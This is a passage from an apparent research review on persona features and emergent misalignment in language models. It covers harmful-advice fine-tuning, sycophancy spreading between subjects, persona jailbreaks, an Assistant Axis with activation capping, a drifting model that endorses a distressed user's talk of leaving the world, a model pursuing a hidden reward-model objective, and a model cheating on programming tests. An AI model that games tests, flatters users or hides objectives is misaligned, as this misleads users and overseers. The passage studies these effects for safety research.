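In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the SAE comparison on four open models. They fine-tuned each on harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared it with a version trained on good advice from the same field. This excludes changes caused only by the subject matter. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active. Features for refusal,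 empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

The researchers steered the well-behaved versions with 25 to 39 features per model, chosen because their descriptions seemed relevant. About a fifth of these caused misalignment. The table compares the most effective feature in each model with the most harmful fine-tune.

| Model | Misaligned after fine-tuning | Misaligned after steering with one feature |
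|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% | 16% |

Features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment. The size of a feature's change did not predict its effect when steered, so comparing features before and after fine-tuning can suggest candidates but can't show which ones cause misalignment.

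Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and much mockery. Fine-tuning on these documents, rewritten as answers to prompts, did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Fine-tuning on those raised misalignment to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random documents.

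The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. Unlike a page about a villain, a harmful reply to a user shows how the assistant itself behaves. But the human-written documents also differ from normal replies in style, and training on them made the model less coherent. A fairer test would use harmful replies that people wrote in the usual format.

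Some attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have failed. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein, who report that it largely fails to appear across open models. Drake and Eberstadt found that it depends on the fine-tuning method and how much of the model that method can change.

### How far a persona spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define a persona purely by behaviour, and measure how far it spreads from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models under many settings and found that the rates of bad behaviour followed a common line:

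Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate of the behaviour in the training subject and p_out is its rate in another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, and the slope β describes how strongly one rate follows the other. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, the line accounted for 97% of the variance.

Common ways of limiting training, such as smaller weight changes, mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread by making the model learn less. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope to 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three. If α were −0.5, a value chosen for illustration, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would also give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 79% of the time at the higher slope and 60% at the lower one. So fairly narrow solutions exist, and how easily training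 reaches them depends on which layers it can change.

Sycophancy spread almost completely, whichever layers the researchers trained. A model that flattered users about legal questions flattered them about as often on other subjects. This is consistent with the model having learned a general trait, but flattery may also be easier to apply to a new subject than unsafe advice, which requires the model to generate something dangerous.

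Good behaviour can spread too. Wang and colleagues cite work by Joshi and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated ones. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies how training under one system prompt affects behaviour under others. Training on a task called "Goblin" without a system prompt moved the persona vectors for other prompts closer to the default one, and later fine-tuning under those prompts generalised more widely. Trained behaviour seems to spread more easily between personas that are closer together in the model's activations.

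### More than a change of character

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested whether fine-tuning makes a model worse at playing other characters or only replaces the assistant with a villain. They had each of four large models play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. The characters also gave less consistent answers when asked again. General knowledge did not decline measurably.

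Costa and Vicente conclude that the model's ability to distinguish characters deteriorates. Fine-tuning on secure code reduced their measure of consistency by 60%, and fine-tuning on insecure code reduced it by 75%, so much of the loss came from fine-tuning itself. Still, the larger drop with insecure code suggests that emergent misalignment affects more than which character the model plays.

Correcting one trait can leave a model misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model raised its honesty score above the original level, but at least 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned.

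### How well the label fits

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for the label "character" because the changes in behaviour are coherent and persistent, and leave the model's abilities intact. Harmfulness in general could have the same effects, so the label needs supporting evidence about what activates the features and what they do.

In ordinary text, the toxic persona feature is most active in quotations from morally questionable people, such as airmen joking about firing at mansions. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. It separated these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. This suggests that the feature represents a character rather than a topic such as violence, but it could instead be responding to offensive language, which may be more common in the character descriptions.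 Testing it on detailed descriptions of kind characters, and on equally offensive text without a character, would help to distinguish these explanations.

The evidence from steering is more mixed. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, although most of the models had learned to give wrong advice. A feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Several of the other eight features also represent sarcasm, and one represents understatement. These could belong to a character, but "tone" describes them at least as well. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25% by strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, so an intervention can restore good behaviour without targeting a harmful persona.

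The effects meet the standard of organisation, because one direction changes answers to many unrelated questions in ways you would expect from an evil character. "Persona" is a reasonable name for the toxic feature and for the group of features that fine-tuning activates together, but not for every individual feature in the group.

As with the sycophancy vector, it is unclear whether the toxic feature is specific to the assistant's character. Researchers could test this by steering a model towards the feature and asking for a story in which a kind guard catches Tom with the keys. If the guard also becomes cruel, the feature affects whichever character the model is writing. If he stays kind while the model's own advice to the user turns harmful, the feature is more closely tied to the assistant.

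## The Assistant as one character among many

If fine-tuning can put a villain the model has already learned into the assistant's role, the ordinary, helpful Assistant may have come to fill that role in the same way. A model that learns to predict human text has to imitate novelists, politicians and people arguing on forums. Post-training may then select and refine one of the characters the model has learned, rather than build an assistant from nothing.

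The idea is several years old. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to represent the agents who produce text, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play is a useful way to understand how chatbots behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) named the idea and made it more precise.

### Training as evidence about a character

According to the persona selection model, pre-training gives a language model a probability distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the Assistant. Each example in post-training then acts as evidence. Characters who would have given that reply become more probable, and the others become less so. This is Bayes' rule. For a character c, a prompt x and a reply y:

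P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with a probability of 98% for an honest assistant and 2% for a malicious one. The honest one would write insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%. After one insecure program, the probability of the malicious character rises to 51%, and after two, to 98%. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, so the probabilities don't change. This would explain both emergent misalignment and why it largely disappears when the insecure code is for a security course.

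The account also covers some stranger results. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States has 38 states. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer, which makes sense if the Assistant is partly made out of human characters.

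The theory allows for exceptions. The Assistant can vary between conversations, because each conversation is further evidence about who is speaking. Post-training can teach new skills, and the simulation can go wrong. When an AI assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the limits of the underlying model, not to the character. That seems reasonable, but so many exceptions make the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone.

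The theory's predictions about activations are easier to test. The model should represent the Assistant's traits before post-training and use the same representations for other characters. Changes in the Assistant's character should appear as shifts along those representations. Evidence against the theory would include a feature that controls the Assistant's behaviour but has no counterpart in the base model, or a goal that influences the text no matter which character the model is writing.

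The toxic persona feature, which is active on quotations from morally questionable people, fits these predictions. SAEs trained on a base model also tend to work well on its post-trained version, which means that many features keep their meaning. But Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased. If features from pre-training are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers would mostly find the old ones even if post-training had created many others.

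### The Assistant among 275 roles

*The Assistant Axis* maps where the Assistant lies among other characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, including reviewer, pirate, ghost and hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 replies for each role. A language model judge sorted the replies by whether the model had fully taken on the role, had played it while still identifying as an AI, or hadn't played it at all. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies to get separate vectors for full and partial role-play of each role. They also collected replies from the model in its default character.

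To find out how the roles differ, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first direction had characters such as bards and ghosts towards one end and consultants and reviewers towards the other. The roles had similar positions along it in each model, with correlations above 0.92.

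The default Assistant was almost at the end of this line. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it was only 0.03 from the edge, whereas on the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either edge. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a contrast vector:

a = mean(h | default Assistant) − mean(h | fully played roles)

At the middle layer, its cosine with the first direction was above 0.71 in every model.

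Steering a base model is a good way to test whether the axis measures only how far a model obeys an instruction to play a role, because there is no such instruction to obey. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions as they continued sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the completions describe more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore had a related meaning before post-training, which presumably added the association with being an AI.

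When the researchers told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it talked about praying to "the god of the code". Steering toward the Assistant made all three models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, which succeeded 65–89% of the time without steering.

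The axis leaves out most of what makes up a character. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Together, the directions the researchers found account for only 19–34% of the variance in activations during ordinary replies, though much of that variance probably concerns subject matter and grammar.

### Drift, and what causes it

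The researchers then looked for drift by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each target model had 100 conversations with each simulated user in each of four areas. The models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved far towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This pattern held whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

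This could be a gradual loss of character or just a response to the user's latest message. When the researchers tried to predict the model's position on the axis from the text of that message, it accounted for 53–77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

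I would put this less strongly, 

because the prediction didn't take the model's previous position into account, and a user's twelfth message usually reflects the previous eleven. A message also reveals whether the conversation is about code or grief, which could explain much of the 53–77% by itself. Sending the same message after two different conversations would be a cleaner test.

One case study shows that a model can recover. A jailbreak told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen moved far from the Assistant end. A series of practical questions then brought it back, even though the jailbreak was still in the conversation. Qwen had consistently supplied unethical information until then, but it now refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

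Position also predicts behaviour to some extent. When the researchers followed a role-played reply with a harmful question, the model's distance from the Assistant correlated at 0.39–0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

### Capping the activations

Activation capping limits drift by stopping the projection onto the axis from falling below a threshold, τ:

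h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would shift the activations in both cases.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which is close to the average for the default Assistant. Capping worked well only across several layers at once, and they chose 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping these layers reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers selected these settings by comparing many options on the same measures, so the figures may be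 slightly optimistic.

None of the four tests covers fiction or role-play that a user wants. Performance may drop most there, since requests for a particular authorial voice are among the messages that move a model away from the Assistant.

Capping seems to have helped in the conversations where drift did most harm. One simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and eventually wrote about leaving the world behind, and Llama's reply endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the replies identified signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to connect with other people. These are selected examples with simulated users, and none of the models was a frontier or reasoning model.

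### Role-played personas and story characters

The axis measures how far a role is from the Assistant, but not which parts of the Assistant remain when the model plays another role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to identify these parts. They studied Gemma-3-4B-IT in three settings: as the default Assistant, as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the writer of a story with its own characters. Most of their 42,500 examples contained strong emotions, which they expected to bring out differences between speakers.

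They recorded features at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". They dropped features that were rare, equally common everywhere or dependent on the exact wording of the instructions. After they steered with the rest and had a language model describe the effects, 529 features across three layers remained. The table shows how many of these were present in both of two settings. A feature counts as present in a setting if its average activation there is at least half its highest average in any setting.

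| Settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Role-play and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Fifteen features made other speakers more like the Assistant. For example, they made a dog offer help or describe itself as an AI. None of 150 random directions did this. The features for the Assistant's behavioural traits were active in 82% of the Assistant examples on average, 57% of the role-play examples and at most 2.2% of the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played personas keep a core of the Assistant and add their own traits to it, while story characters lack this core.

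The setup may account for part of the difference. In both the Assistant and role-play settings, an emotional user is talking to the model, while in the story setting the user only asks for a story. One of the core features makes the speaker validate the user's feelings, and it was active in at least 99.5% of examples for the Assistant and all four personas. But a kind character, such as the dog, would comfort an unhappy user even if it shared nothing with the Assistant. Testing a hostile persona, such as an interrogator, would help separate the Assistant's traits from the normal features of a sympathetic reply. An early feature for having an artificial identity is better evidence of a shared core, since it was active in 47–99% of examples even across these personas, but it is also the one exception to the 2.2% limit in stories.

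The study also found features that distinguish immersed writing from the Assistant's usual detachment. One was active in every story and almost every example from three of the personas, but in only 4% of the Assistant examples. It was active in 45% of the examples from the teacher, whose style is closest to the Assistant's. When the researchers steered the model against this feature, the characters became simpler and the model often began with an assistant's preamble, as if the Assistant were trying to write a story.

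In the Assistant's replies, this feature was most often active when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and some of those replies contained stage directions. In longer emotional conversations, Gemma entered this mode immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns. So some of the apparent drift along the Assistant Axis may be the model switching to the way it writes fiction.

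### What post-training gives the Assistant

Other evidence suggests that post-training gives the Assistant a special status among the characters. In the J-lens experiments, the Assistant's alarm at an overdose appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. *Verbalizable Representations* suggests this happens because a post-trained model, unlike a base model, doesn't have to predict what the user will write next, so it can use the positions in the user's message to prepare the Assistant's response.

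They also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its default character with the same model playing 40 other characters, from a demon to a parent. During role-play, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the readout at the start of the model's turn. The words didn't rank high when the system prompt identified the model as Claude, and they never ranked high in the base model on the same text. This suggests that the model doesn't treat the Assistant as just one more character.

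The same words appeared in 12 long conversations in which the Assistant gradually drifted out of character. But a different model wrote those conversations, so the words might be a sign of text that Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't have written, rather than of drift.

In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it normally rejects. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the readout, much more strongly than in the base model or when the imposed choice was a factual error. Yet the model argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases. It did so in only 3% of cases when the imposed choice was a factual error or the wrong preference for a person described in the prompt.

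The readout therefore contains a conflict specific to the Assistant's own preferences that doesn't appear in the text. But the researchers only read these representations and didn't change them, so it is unclear whether "fictional" or "BUT" influences anything the model writes. The Assistant could also hold a privileged position and still be a character. An actor who has played one part for years may notice every departure from it, and post-training gives a model a lot of practice at one part.

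### A hidden objective as part of the character

In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the model that adds chocolate to recipes to get higher scores from the systems that rate its replies. Lindsey and colleagues examined the model with attribution graphs the same year and found that features linked to those systems' biases were active on the Assistant's turns even when no bias was relevant. They concluded that the objective had become part of the model's representation of the Assistant.

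This agrees with the J-lens readouts, in which "reward" and "bias" appeared whatever the request, only slightly less often for unrelated questions than for requests that gave the model a chance to act on the objective. They appeared alongside words such as "assistant" and "bot", which are normally in the model's readout at the start of a reply. The logit lens did not show "reward" or "bias".

If a goal is stored with the character, a monitor could find it on a harmless prompt like "What is 17 times 23?", without getting the model to act on it. But the features and the words in the readout may both reflect a belief learned in training, such as the one about Pangolin, rather than a goal.

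Researchers could learn more by asking the model for a story about a human baker making banana bread. If the features become inactive and the baker leaves out the chocolate, the objective is specific to the Assistant. If the chocolate still appears, the objective affects the model's writing more generally.

Some trained dispositions are present only some of the time. In the model that learned to cheat on programming tests, the words linked to deception appeared in the readout only for coding requests. A monitor that tested this model only on arithmetic or recipes would have missed this disposition.

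### Whether something stands behind the character

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what lies outside the Assistant. At one extreme, the language model is an alien agent with goals of its own, and the Assistant is a mask it can take off. At the other, the language model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters inside it.

Their observations of text outside the chat format count against a strong version of the first view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as a user's message, it treated them as part of a computer file and continued with the file's metadata. We might expect an agent with persistent goals to show some sign of them here, but the model behaved like a base model predicting a document.

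A coin-flip experiment is harder to reconcile with a neutral simulation. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would give it a maths problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The user's message broke off just before the result, and the model had to complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model gave the two sides roughly equal chances.

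Here the Assistant's preferences have affected somebody else's words. An agent behind the mask could produce this result, but the J-lens findings suggest a less dramatic explanation. Post-training may make the model prepare the Assistant's reactions while reading the user's message, so the Assistant's aversion to the second task could already be active when the model predicts the coin flip. Researchers could test this by suppressing those reactions partway through the user's message and checking whether the chances return to 50%.

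Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle the question. The activation studies support a position between the extremes, in which the Assistant is built largely from characters the model already had but influences more of the model's processing than those characters do. The studies offer no evidence of a separate agent, but most of them would miss one if it existed, because they start from known characters and compare the Assistant with them.

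The source of a goal outside the Assistant might also be much simpler than an alien agent. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. The model might learn to try different personas until one holds the user's attention, even if no persona has that goal. Persona vectors could show nothing wrong with any of the personas, so researchers would have to look at what the model represents just before it switches between them.
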